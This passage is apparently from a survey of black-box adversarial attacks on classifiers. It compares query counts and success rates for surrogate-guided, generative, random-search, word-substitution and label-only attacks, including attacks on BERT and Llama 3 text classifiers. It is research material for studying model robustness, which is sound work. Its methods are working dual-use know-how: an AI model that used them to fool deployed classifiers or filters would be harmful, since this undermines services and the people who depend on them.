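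| With surrogate, best λ | 98.1% | 745 | 93.8% | 979 |
| With tiles | 99.1% | 910 | 97.2% | 1,034 |
| With tiles and surrogate, best λ | 99.1% | 649 | 97.3% | 812 |
| Bandits, both priors | 97.2% | 874 | 94.7% | 1,099 |

A badly used prior can hurt an attack. With a fixed weight, the surrogate saved no queries under the maximum norm and lowered the success rate by nine percentage points. With the best weight, it cut the average number of queries under the Euclidean norm by 43%. The saving was 61% on ResNet-50, which has the same basic design as the surrogate.

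How the attacker mixes in the surrogate matters less than choosing the right weight. Cheng and colleagues also tried taking a weighted average of the surrogate's gradient and an ordinary random estimate. With the best weight, this method averaged 735 queries on Inception v3 for Euclidean distance, almost the same as P-RGF.

Priors helped even more against defences. Against random changes to the input, the attack's success rate was 19.5% without priors, 54.9% with tiles, 60.4% with a surrogate and 82.3% with both. Against JPEG compression, tiles helped more than the surrogate. Tiles raised the success rate from 41.5% to 70.4%, while the surrogate raised it to 61.4%. This may be because compression removes fine noise more readily than broad patches of colour.

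### Surrogates of the wrong kind

P-RGF can always fall back on random directions. Some other attacks search only among changes derived from their surrogates, which saves queries but leaves no alternative if all those changes are poor. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested two such attacks. BASES combines ten surrogates and uses queries only to adjust the weight given to each, so it has ten unknowns instead of hundreds of thousands. TREMBA uses four surrogates to train a network that generates perturbations, then searches over that network's compact inputs.

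With a perturbation limit of 4/255, BASES succeeded on 81.1% of images and TREMBA on 89.6% against a normally trained ResNet-50. Against a version trained on adversarial examples, they succeeded on only 2.8% and 3.6%, and quadrupling their query budgets did not close the gap. Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, succeeded on 16.1%, and the white-box suite AutoAttack on 43.8%. Many images therefore had adversarial examples within the limit that BASES and TREMBA missed because their surrogates led them in the wrong directions.

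All the surrogates in those tests had normal training. When Djilani and colleagues switched to surrogates trained for robustness, the success rate of BASES against one of the most robust models rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Against the normal ResNet-50, the same switch lowered it from 81.1% to 17.9%. An attacker therefore has to know, or find out, whether the target was trained for robustness.

A surrogate can also guide the search without restricting it. The greedy attack of Wang and colleagues uses one to decide which pixels to try first. This took fewer queries on average than a random order, especially on large images. A bad surrogate would waste queries, but the attack could still try any pixel.

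### Searching inside a generative model

A generative model learns what images look like and can turn a list of latent numbers into an image. An attacker can vary those numbers instead of the pixels, so most queries test changes with some visual structure. AutoZOOM's autoencoder was an early version of this idea.

In *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) used a neural process, a network that predicts each pixel value from its position and a set of latent numbers. They trained it on unaltered images, fixed its weights, then used the NES method to adjust the latent numbers. After each change, the attack pulled the reconstructed image back within the perturbation limit.

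One experiment compared three attacks on 100 ImageNet images with ε set to 0.05. For untargeted attacks, the neural process averaged 867 queries, bandits 1,165 and NES 3,985, and all three succeeded on every image. For targeted attacks, the neural process averaged 8,001 queries, bandits 25,341 and NES 33,360, but the neural process failed on about 2% of images.

On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues tried two sets of latent numbers, one with 128 for the whole image and one with 128 for each of the 3,072 pixel values (393,216 in total). The attack needed fewer queries with the larger set, 94 compared with 144, so the advantage did not come simply from having fewer unknowns. The network could also reproduce adversarial examples but not images with random noise added. These results suggest that the network saved queries by filtering out useless changes, however many numbers the attacker had to adjust.

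Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in steps, are a stronger prior. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first run the model backwards to turn the original image into a partly noisy latent version, then remove the noise in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, a score-based method such as NES adjusts the latent numbers to make the target's answer less accurate. Each of these six adjustments uses at most 120 queries, so the budget is 720 per image.

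The best of the six methods tested in this space uses one-sided random estimates and lowered the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. The strongest attack that relied only on surrogates lowered it to 17.7%. A method that changed one latent number at a time lowered it only to 70.8%, so a good prior did not make up for a slow update rule.

The prior also had little effect without the search. When Chen and colleagues steered the diffusion model towards the class that the target ranked second, without adjusting the latent numbers, ResNet-50 still classified 85.2% of images correctly. Adjusting the latent numbers alone, with 60 queries each time, reduced this to 20.8%, and doing both reduced it to 14.2%.

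*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, by Song, Go and Jung (2026), searches over written instructions for editing an image. A language model proposes edits to the background, weather or materials in a photograph, and an image editor carries them out. The attack queries the target after each edit, combines edits that bring the target closer to a mistake, and feeds the results back to the language model. With a limit of 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 94.1% of images against ResNet-50 and averaged 9.1 queries per success.

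Neither 2026 attack limits the change to each pixel, so their query counts can't be compared directly with those for ε = 0.05. A new background may change most of the image. Song and colleagues use a language model to check that the main object is still there, but this is much looser than a perturbation limit.

### Costs outside the query count

Query counts don't include the work of building the prior. Bai and colleagues trained their neural process for about 72 hours on one graphics card before attacking ImageNet. The attacker does this training only once, so it matters less when there are many images to attack.

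Song and colleagues measured preparation times for their own attack and four older ones with learned priors. AdvFlow searches inside a generative model. DIFAttack trains an autoencoder on pairs of original and adversarial images. CGAttack and MCGAttack learn from surrogates what successful perturbations look like. The success rates are for a budget of 100 queries. Swin is a classifier with a different design from ResNet-50.

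| Attack | Training beforehand | Time per image | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 11 minutes | 132 seconds | 18.6% | 4.1% |
| DIFAttack | 1.4 hours | 198 seconds | 46.7% | 23.9% |
| CGAttack | 4.3 hours | 730 seconds | 44.0% | 19.5% |
| MCGAttack | 19.3 hours | 1,052 seconds | 82.6% | 23.8% |
| Edits by instruction | None | 26 seconds | 94.1% | 89.3% |

The "none" in the last row means that the attacker trained nothing, but the attack relies on an image editor and a language model that other people had already trained. MCGAttack had the longest preparation of the five and did well on ResNet-50, but lost most of its advantage on Swin.

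Surrogates also require suitable training data. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the surrogate and the targets were all ImageNet classifiers with the same 1,000 classes. Someone attacking a commercial service may not have the target's training data or know its number of classes. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) argues that having the data, or even knowing the number of classes, breaks the black-box assumption, and found that such knowledge inflates the measured success of transfer attacks.

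An attacker without suitable data can train a surrogate on the target's replies, but that takes queries too. Ilyas and colleagues note that it usually needs more queries overall than estimating gradients, but becomes more attractive as the number of images grows. Krone and colleagues describe two attacks, LeBA and Simulator, that keep updating the surrogate with the replies they receive during the attack, so the same queries are used to attack the target and train the surrogate.

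## Experiments on searching without a gradient

A gradient estimate only helps an attack decide which values to raise and which to lower. Some attacks skip the estimate and search directly among the corners of the permitted box, where every value has changed by +ε or −ε. On Inception v3 with ε at 0.05, untargeted attacks using NES needed an average of 1,660 queries. By the end of 2019, direct search had reduced that average to about 200 because it tried changes that suit images.

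### Local search on blocks

In the running example, the first step of a greedy search would take about 268,000 queries, because the attacker has to try raising each value to find the best one. Moon and colleagues made greedy search practical by working with blocks of pixels and reusing earlier measurements.

The attack builds the perturbation on a 256 by 256 grid and stretches it to 299 by 299. The first blocks measure 32 by 32 and cover one colour channel each, which gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. When the search over these blocks ends, each block splits into four and the search continues from the signs already found.

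Even with 192 blocks, a plain greedy search that raised half of them would take about 13,900 queries, because it measures every remaining block again after each change. Lazy evaluation avoids most of these queries. The attacker measures each block's gain once, ranks the blocks, and from then on remeasures only the block at the top. If that block's new gain is still higher than the old gain of the block below it, the attacker raises the top block. Otherwise, the attacker moves it down to its new place in the ranking and remeasures the new top block.

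With diminishing returns, a block's old gain can only overestimate its current one, so a block that stays on top after being remeasured is the best choice. A classifier's loss does not always have diminishing returns, so the attacker may take too long to get to a block whose gain has grown. When no block has a positive gain left, the attacker goes through the raised blocks in the same way and lowers any block if that would increase the loss. The attack handles 64 blocks at a time, so it can start making changes before it has measured the whole grid.

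Moon and colleagues compared this search with NES and the bandit attack on Inception v3, with budgets of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack | Untargeted: success | Average queries | Average where NES succeeded | Targeted: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 1,660 | 99.7% | 16,284 |
| Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 603 | 92.3% | 26,421 |
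| Local search | 98.5% | 722 | 376 | 99.9% | 7,485 |

The bandit attack did worse than NES on targeted attacks, perhaps partly because of how it was tuned. The paper that introduced it gave no settings for that task, so Moon and colleagues had to find their own. Local search has only one setting, the initial block size, and its success rate stayed high at sizes of 32, 64 and 128.

Half of the successful untargeted attacks took no more than 237 queries. Measuring each of the 192 initial blocks once takes 192 queries, so many of these attacks must have ended on the coarsest grid. They needed to find good signs for only 192 blocks rather than for all 268,203 input values.

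Local search's lead over bandits shrank as the perturbation limit, ε, got smaller. On the images where NES succeeded, local search used 38% fewer queries than bandits at an ε of 0.05, but only 19% fewer at 0.01. At the lower limit, it succeeded on 81.3% of all images, compared with 99.5% for white-box PGD. A likely cause is that an attack needs more correct signs when the limit is smaller, and can't get them with coarse blocks. Interactions between pixels are an unlikely cause, since they tend to matter less when ε is small.

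### Flipping halves and quarters

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter attack also works from large blocks to small ones. It starts with any guess at the signs and flips them all. Then it flips the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, and undoes any flip that lowers the loss.

In the best case this is very fast. The table shows an example with eight values whose slopes are all +1 and a first guess that is right for the first four. The loss is relative to the original image, in units of ε.

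| Query | Signs tried | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + − − − − | 0 | Start |
| 2 | − − − − + + + + | 0 | Keep, since the loss is no lower |
| 3 | + + + + + + + + | 8 | Keep |

Three queries would also be enough for a million values, while flipping them one by one would take a million and one. But the example is idealised because the slopes are equal and the wrong signs fill exactly one half. If right and wrong signs alternate, flipping any larger block leaves the loss unchanged, and only the single flips at the end help. For eight values, the search then takes 16 queries, compared with nine for flipping each value once.

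An attack on a large image stops long before it flips single values, so its success depends on how much the early flips raise the loss. If the slopes are equally large and their signs have no pattern, settling K equal blocks raises the loss by about 0.8√(K/d) times as much as a full FGSM step would. In the running example, settling 512 blocks takes 1,024 queries and achieves 3.5% of the full step's gain. Measuring 1,000 random directions and stepping along the signs of the estimated gradient would achieve about 5%.

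SignHunter would do slightly worse than gradient estimation on a gradient without a pattern. It does better on real images, likely in part because neighbouring pixels tend to need the same sign, so whole blocks are mostly right or mostly wrong. Also, while NES uses small probes, each SignHunter query tests a complete perturbation of the maximum allowed size, which may fool the model immediately.

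Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that SignHunter used 2.5 times fewer queries than the earlier attacks they tested, averaged over three image datasets and two norms. On ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits, it succeeded on every image under the maximum norm, with an average of 12 queries. They also prove that a complete search does at least as well as FGSM if the straight-line approximation holds. A complete search would take about 536,000 queries for the running example, while their limit was 10,000.

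SignHunter is weaker when the limit is on Euclidean distance, because it changes every value by the same amount. On a digit image of 784 pixels, a Euclidean limit of 3 allows a change of about 0.11 to every pixel or 0.95 to each of ten pixels, but SignHunter can only change every pixel. On ImageNet with a Euclidean limit, the bandits attack needed fewer queries than SignHunter for any success rate above about 35%.

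### Random changes

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) shows that a search can be very simple. Its attack, SimBA, picks a random direction from a fixed set and adds a small step in that direction. If the probability of the correct class doesn't fall, it subtracts the step instead, and if that fails too, it picks another direction. The directions are either single pixel values or smooth wave patterns.

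The directions are all perpendicular, so no step cancels another, and T accepted steps of length s always add up to a change of length s√T. But Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the steps are small and that the attack can't undo a step that later turns out to be bad.

In Square Attack, every proposal changes pixels by the full limit, ε, and can overwrite earlier changes. The attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel by ε. The first squares cover 5% of the image, which is 67 by 67 pixels on Inception v3. The area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, then several more times, until the squares measure about 4 by 4 pixels. The loss is the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score.

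Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, with ε at 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. They took the local search figures from its original paper, which covered only Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3: failures | Average queries | Median | ResNet-50: average | VGG-16: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 727 | 394 |
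| Local search | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 129 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 73 | 31 |

Square Attack uses only one bit of information from each reply, whether the loss has improved. NES and bandit attacks also use the size of the change to estimate gradients, yet they need several times as many queries. The quality of the proposed perturbations evidently matters more than how much information the attacker extracts from each reply.

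Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled that model on at least half of the images. Low medians for untargeted attacks at this limit can therefore reflect a good first guess as much as a good update rule.

### What the squares contribute

Andriushchenko and colleagues also changed one part of the attack at a time and ran each version on 1,000 images against ResNet-50. Every version succeeded on every image, so all the averages cover the same images. In the table, "one per colour" means all the changed pixel values move in the same direction within a colour channel.

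| Pixels changed | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The versions in the second and last rows change the same number of pixels with the same choice of colours, and differ only in where those pixels lie. Gathering them into a square cuts the average from 339 queries to 73. Giving the square a single colour instead of random signs cuts the average from 153 to 73. The box has the same number of corners in every row, so the number of corners can't be why one version needs more than five times as many queries as another.

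A rectangle does nearly as well as a square, which suggests that the main benefit comes from changing neighbouring pixels together. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain this by the design of convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small filter across the image. A change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole window. With 3-by-3 filters, a 6-by-6 square covers 16 whole windows and a 4-by-9 rectangle covers 14. If the same number of pixels were scattered over a photograph, they would almost never cover a whole window.

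"Square Attack" (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) proves that a version of its random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes a smooth loss and no limit on the perturbation. It covers a version with independent random signs, not the faster version that uses squares of a single colour. The proof gives some reason to expect the search to make progress, but it doesn't explain the attack's low query counts.

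### Choosing which pixels to change

Attacking images is also a truly discrete problem when the attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) applies random search to this case. The attack starts by setting every colour channel of k random pixels to its minimum or maximum. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others with new random colours, and keeps the swap if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels per step as the attack goes on.

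A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and the number of ways to choose 150 of them has 443 digits, without counting the choice of colours. The attack nevertheless succeeded on every image against an ImageNet version of VGG-16, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

When attacks could change only 50 pixels, random search with a budget of 10,000 queries left ResNet-50 wrong on 95.8% of images, while a white-box PGD attack adapted to this constraint left it wrong on 81.2%. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to all pixels and is much less useful for choosing which 50 pixels to repaint completely. The discrete constraint therefore removed much of the white-box attacker's advantage, but it did not make the search slow for an attacker who saw only the model's scores.

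### Rules that adjust themselves

Square Attack uses the same hand-tuned schedule of square sizes for every image. Yatsura and colleagues replaced it with two small networks, one that sets the size of the next square and one that sets the probability of each colour. Both networks use the number of queries so far and the recent success rate of proposals as inputs. They trained the networks using 1,000-query attacks on a white-box CIFAR-10 model.

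The rule for sizes shrinks the squares more slowly while many proposals succeed, which makes sense because frequent success means coarse changes still help. The rule for colours came to favour black and white, which move all three channels in the same direction. In one test, each came up about 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a uniform choice.

Yatsura and colleagues then used the same two networks on ImageNet classifiers without further training. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images on which the attack had not yet succeeded, excluding images the model misclassified before the attack.

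| Classifier | Attack | Untargeted, 500 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 8.8 | 0.0 | 75.1 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Learned rules | 2.9 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 12.1 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 2.8 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 17.4 |
| VGG-16 | Learned rules | 1.8 | 0.0 | 45.2 | 3.5 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 16.6 | 1.0 | 76.4 | 59.8 |
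| Inception v3 | Learned rules | 10.2 | 1.3 | 70.6 | 49.5 |

Untargeted attacks left little room for improvement, and on Inception v3 the learned rules were slightly worse at 5,000 queries. The gains were much larger for targeted attacks. Rules learned on images of 32 by 32 pixels worked even on photographs with dozens of times as many values. The rules specify when to make finer changes, which seems to depend little on the particular model.

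### A small model of past replies

RIBA (Krone et al., 2026) learns from scratch on each image. Unlike random search, which discards rejected proposals, it stores every perturbation with its result and trains two components on this data.

1. **Actor.** For each value of the perturbation, the actor holds an average and a spread. The attacker draws a perturbation from these, squeezes it into the limit and queries the target.
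2. **Reward.** The attacker records the logarithm of the highest wrong probability minus the logarithm of the correct one. The attack has succeeded when this is positive.
3. **Critic.** A small network learns to predict the reward from the perturbation, with 40 updates per query.
4. **Improvement.** The actor changes its averages and spreads to raise the predicted reward, with 120 updates per query. The gradient for these updates comes from backpropagation through the critic, which the attacker owns.

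The attacker's own computer therefore runs 160 updates for each query. Each update takes little compute because the critic has only six hidden units. The critic still has about 18,000 adjustable weights on CIFAR-10 and only about 100 replies to learn from in an average attack, so it can't be an accurate copy of the target. Its gradient at any point is a mixture of six patterns. This makes RIBA closer to gradient estimation with a memory than to a search through combinations.

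Krone and colleagues compared three attacks on ordinary classifiers, with ε set to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Target | Attack | Success | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
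| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA clearly beat Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA's settings. On ImageNet, RIBA needed more queries on average against both models, and its median was lower only against the transformer. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's initial stripes suit convolutional networks but are a poor starting point against a transformer.

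RIBA needed fewer queries than Square Attack on difficult images, averaging 2,069 against 2,779 on the hardest 5% for Inception v3. These images account for more than half of Square Attack's overall average. A stored history seems to help more in long attacks than in those that a lucky first guess can finish.

RIBA's extra computation explains only a little of its efficiency. In tests on 200 CIFAR-10 images, cutting the actor's updates from 120 per query to 20 raised the average number of queries from 107 to 120. Removing the logarithm from the reward raised the average to 579, because small changes in a tiny probability then barely affect the reward.

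The attacker can also send several perturbations at once, before training on any of the replies. With batches of eight, the average attack took 24 batches, or up to 192 queries. Batching is worse for an attacker who pays per query but better for one who mainly wants to save time.

### Settling on a wrong label

An untargeted attack can waste queries by lowering the probability of the correct class without raising any wrong class enough to overtake it. SimBA, for example, uses only the probability of the correct class, so the probability it removes can scatter over the other 999 classes. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this class drift. Their remedy is to run the untargeted attack for a few steps, note which wrong class has the highest probability, and target that class from then on.

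The experiments used 100 ImageNet images per classifier, with ε at 8/255 and up to 10,000 steps. A step takes one query for Square Attack but about 1.4 to 1.5 for SimBA, which sometimes has to try both directions. On ResNet-50, the switch raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70%. Square Attack's rate rose from 81% to 94%, but only in a version that used cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the correct class alone.

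Square Attack with its normal margin loss gained nothing from the switch, succeeding on 98.7% of images either way in a test with up to 15,000 steps. The margin already includes the strongest wrong class, so the attack follows a target even without the switch. The bandit attack gained nothing either, and on VGG-16 its success rate fell from 49% to 41%, though the difference was not statistically significant. For all attacks, the switch had little effect on the easier classifiers and none on two classifiers trained on adversarial examples.

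The choice of target matters a great deal. With a random wrong class as the target on ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on only 14% of images and Square Attack with cross-entropy on 53%. Aiming from the start at the class the model ranked second for the unaltered image worked almost as well as waiting to choose a target, with success rates of 79% and 80% respectively for SimBA. One query therefore supplies most of the information the method uses. The benefit comes from a better loss, and the search through perturbations is unchanged.

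### Searching among words

Search methods for text are hard to compare because a new method often comes with a new list of permitted substitutes, and a longer list makes any search look better. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared several methods using the same substitutes and the same tests for grammar and meaning.

- **Ranking** orders the words by importance, then goes down the list and gives each word its best substitute. To measure importance, the attacker can delete each word in turn and see how far the correct label's probability falls.
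- **Greedy search** tries every substitute in every place, makes the best change and starts again.
- **Beam search** does the same but keeps several versions of the text, here eight, instead of only the best.
- **Genetic search** keeps 60 versions, changes them at random and combines the better ones.
- **Particle swarm search** also keeps 60 versions, and mixes each with the best versions found so far.

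For a text of W words with T substitutes each, the number of queries is proportional to W × T for ranking and W² × T for greedy search. The table shows results against BERT, a 2018 language model, trained here to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The substitutes are synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. The averages cover only successful attacks. Yelp reviews are usually much longer than the film reviews.

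| Search | Yelp: success | Average queries | Film reviews: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranking by gradient (white-box) | 53.7% | 94 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam of eight | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

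Most successful attacks are easy to find. On Yelp, replacing words in random order fooled the model on 53.9% of reviews with 118 queries on average, while the most thorough method used about 245 times as many queries and reached 74.9%. Simpler methods missed adversarial versions of about another fifth of the reviews, which suggests that combinations of words matter there. On the short film reviews, eight parallel versions were enough to match the genetic and swarm methods with a fraction of the queries.

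A more elaborate search isn't necessarily better. Across 15 combinations of model, texts and substitutes, the genetic method used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy methods do so well. *PivotAttack* (2026) gives more weight to interactions between words and looks for groups of words that together keep the label from changing, though it uses only the model's labels.

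Ranking words by gradient saved the one query per word that deletion needs, but in 12 of the 15 combinations, attacks with a black-box ranking succeeded at least as often. The order mattered more when the attacker had more substitutes to choose from. With substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, attacks succeeded on 72.3% of Yelp reviews when they used a random order and on 91.9% when they ranked words by deletion.

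In attacks on long texts, testing every word accounts for many of the queries. An attacker can instead search by halving, which means removing each half of the text in turn, continuing with the half that matters more, and repeating until one word is left. This takes about 16 queries in a review of 215 words, but Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, found that halving took more queries overall than testing every word. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, attacks on film reviews averaged 484 queries with halving and 425 when the attacker tested every word. Each search finds only one word, and the attacks that used halving changed about 9% of the words, or around 19 in a review of that length. Halving can also discard an important word along with an unimportant half.

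The best of the paper's own methods first finds the most important sentence and then tests the words within it. It averaged 362 queries, 25% fewer than halving but only 15% fewer than testing every word. On Llama 3, a much larger language model, the method took 454 queries with the same settings, compared with 430 for testing every word.

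## Experiments where only the label is returned

Most of the attacks so far relied on scores. An attacker who sees only the label learns much less from each query, because most small changes to the input don't change the label. If one random change in a thousand flips the label, each reply carries about 0.011 bits on average, and the attacker needs about 88 queries to learn one bit.

An attacker who sees only labels can use them to construct a score. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues started their label-only attack from an image of the target class, sent many copies with random noise added, and used how often the copies kept the target label in place of a probability. This substitute varies smoothly enough for NES to estimate its gradient, but each value takes a batch of queries, which helps explain the median of 2.7 million queries per attack.

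### Turning labels into distances

Cheng and colleagues found a substitute that takes fewer queries, the boundary-distance function g(θ), which is the distance the image has to move in direction θ before its label changes. Their attack, OPT, searches for the direction with the smallest g(θ). The attacker starts with an image that is already misclassified and uses the queries to shrink the change, so papers usually report the distance reached after a given number of queries. The distances below are Euclidean unless marked otherwise. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 3 spread evenly changes each color value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.

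A binary search measures the distance to the boundary. Suppose the label is correct at distance 0 and wrong at distance 10, and the boundary lies at 6.3.

| Query | Distance tried | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Correct | 5 and 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | Wrong | 5 and 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | Correct | 6.25 and 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.875 | Wrong | 6.25 and 6.875 |

After ten queries the interval is about 0.01 wide. The attacker first steps outwards along a new direction because the label may change more than once along it, and halving alone could then settle on a crossing that isn't the nearest.

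Estimating a slope requires two distances, and the difference between them is small. If a slight turn shortens the distance from 6.300 to 6.295, an interval of 0.01 is too wide to detect the change. The attacker can save queries by starting from the old distance. One query at 6.3 in the new direction shows which side of the boundary that point is on, a second query 1% closer in brackets the boundary, and seven halvings narrow the bracket from 0.063 to 0.0005. The slope therefore takes nine further queries, compared with one when the model returns scores.

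### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced in 2017, measures no slopes at all. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the model misclassifies, and a targeted one from a photograph of the target class. The attacker then repeats two moves:

1. **Sideways.** Take a random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same, and check that the label is still wrong.
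2. **Inwards.** If it is, take a small step towards the original and check again. Keep the new point only if the label is still wrong.

If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens the steps when fewer succeed and lengthens them when more do. At a success rate of one half, each sideways query returns close to one bit of information, but the attacker uses it only to keep or discard one random step.

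On ResNet-50, the walk took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, measured over 20 images. DeepFool, a white-box attack that treats the boundary as flat, took 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network and found slightly smaller changes. Most of the walk's queries refined the image in ways no viewer would notice. In one targeted example, the altered image looked like an ordinary tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, while the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

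Ten runs of a label-only attack on one image ended at essentially two different perturbations of about the same size. This is only one image, but the result resembles what white-box attackers found with PGD, where separate local maxima of the loss had nearly the same value. The result gives little support to the idea that a label-only attacker has to search a huge set of combinations for a rare good one.

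### Random directions and measured distances

OPT applies ordinary gradient estimation to g(θ). In each step it measures the slope of the distance along 20 random directions, averages the results and turns θ accordingly. A line search, which also uses queries, sets how far to turn.

Cheng and colleagues compared OPT with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50.

| Attack | Average queries | Average distance |
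|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 |
| Boundary Attack | 260,797 | 3.77 |
| OPT | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| OPT | 127,086 | 4.71 |
| OPT | 237,342 | 3.11 |
| Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | – | 1.94 |

The paper concludes that OPT needs three to four times fewer queries, but that figure comes from experiments on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the two attacks were much closer. Each of OPT's measurements provides more information than a yes-or-no answer, but requires so many queries that most of the advantage is lost.

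### One query for each sign

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, kept the distance function but stopped measuring it for every random direction. Take the earlier direction with its boundary at 6.3. The attacker turns slightly towards a random direction u and sends one query at distance 6.3 along the new line. If the label is wrong there, the boundary must be nearer than 6.3, so the turn helps. If the label is still correct, the boundary is farther away. One query thus gives the sign of the slope, and the attacker estimates the gradient from Q such queries:

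ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ sign( g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ) ) · u_q.

Here ε is the size of the turn, not the perturbation limit. With Q set to 200, the attacker needs binary searches only for the line search and the new distance at the end of each step.

Throwing away the size of every slope does surprisingly little damage. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derived the average squared cosine between this estimate and the true gradient for perpendicular random directions:

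(1/d) · ( (2/π)(q − 1) + 1 ),

where q is the number of directions. Exact slopes along the same directions would give q/d, so signs keep about 2/π, or 64%, of the squared cosine. Ma and colleagues say that the sign trick significantly reduces accuracy, but by their own formula the cosine falls by only a fifth.

In the running example, where d = 268,203, 200 queries give 200 signs and a cosine of about 0.022. OPT needs nine queries to measure each slope, so the same 200 queries would give it only 22 slopes and a cosine of 0.009. Since the squared cosine grows in proportion to the number of directions, OPT would need about six times as many queries to match the sign estimate. This is consistent with the experiments, where Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks. It also fits the lower bound for noisy comparisons, under which a yes/no reply can be nearly as useful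 as a number.

On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reached an average distance of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. After 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT averaged 1.21, with 90% of 100 images within a distance of 3. The white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner averaged 1.51 and got 80% of images within that distance.

The same paper also tested SVM-OPT, a variant meant to extract more information from the signs. It looks for the shortest gradient that agrees with all 200 replies, instead of adding up the signed directions. The two methods performed almost identically.

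### Estimating the gradient at the boundary

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses one query per random direction, but it estimates which way the boundary faces instead of how the distance to the boundary changes with θ. Each round has three steps.

1. **Search.** A binary search between the current wrong-label image and the original finds a point almost on the boundary.
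2. **Estimate.** The attacker sends B slightly altered copies of that point, adds the random directions that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the correct one. B is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number.
3. **Jump.** The attacker moves along the estimate, further into the wrong-label region, and halves the step until the label there is wrong. The next search then pulls the image back towards the original.

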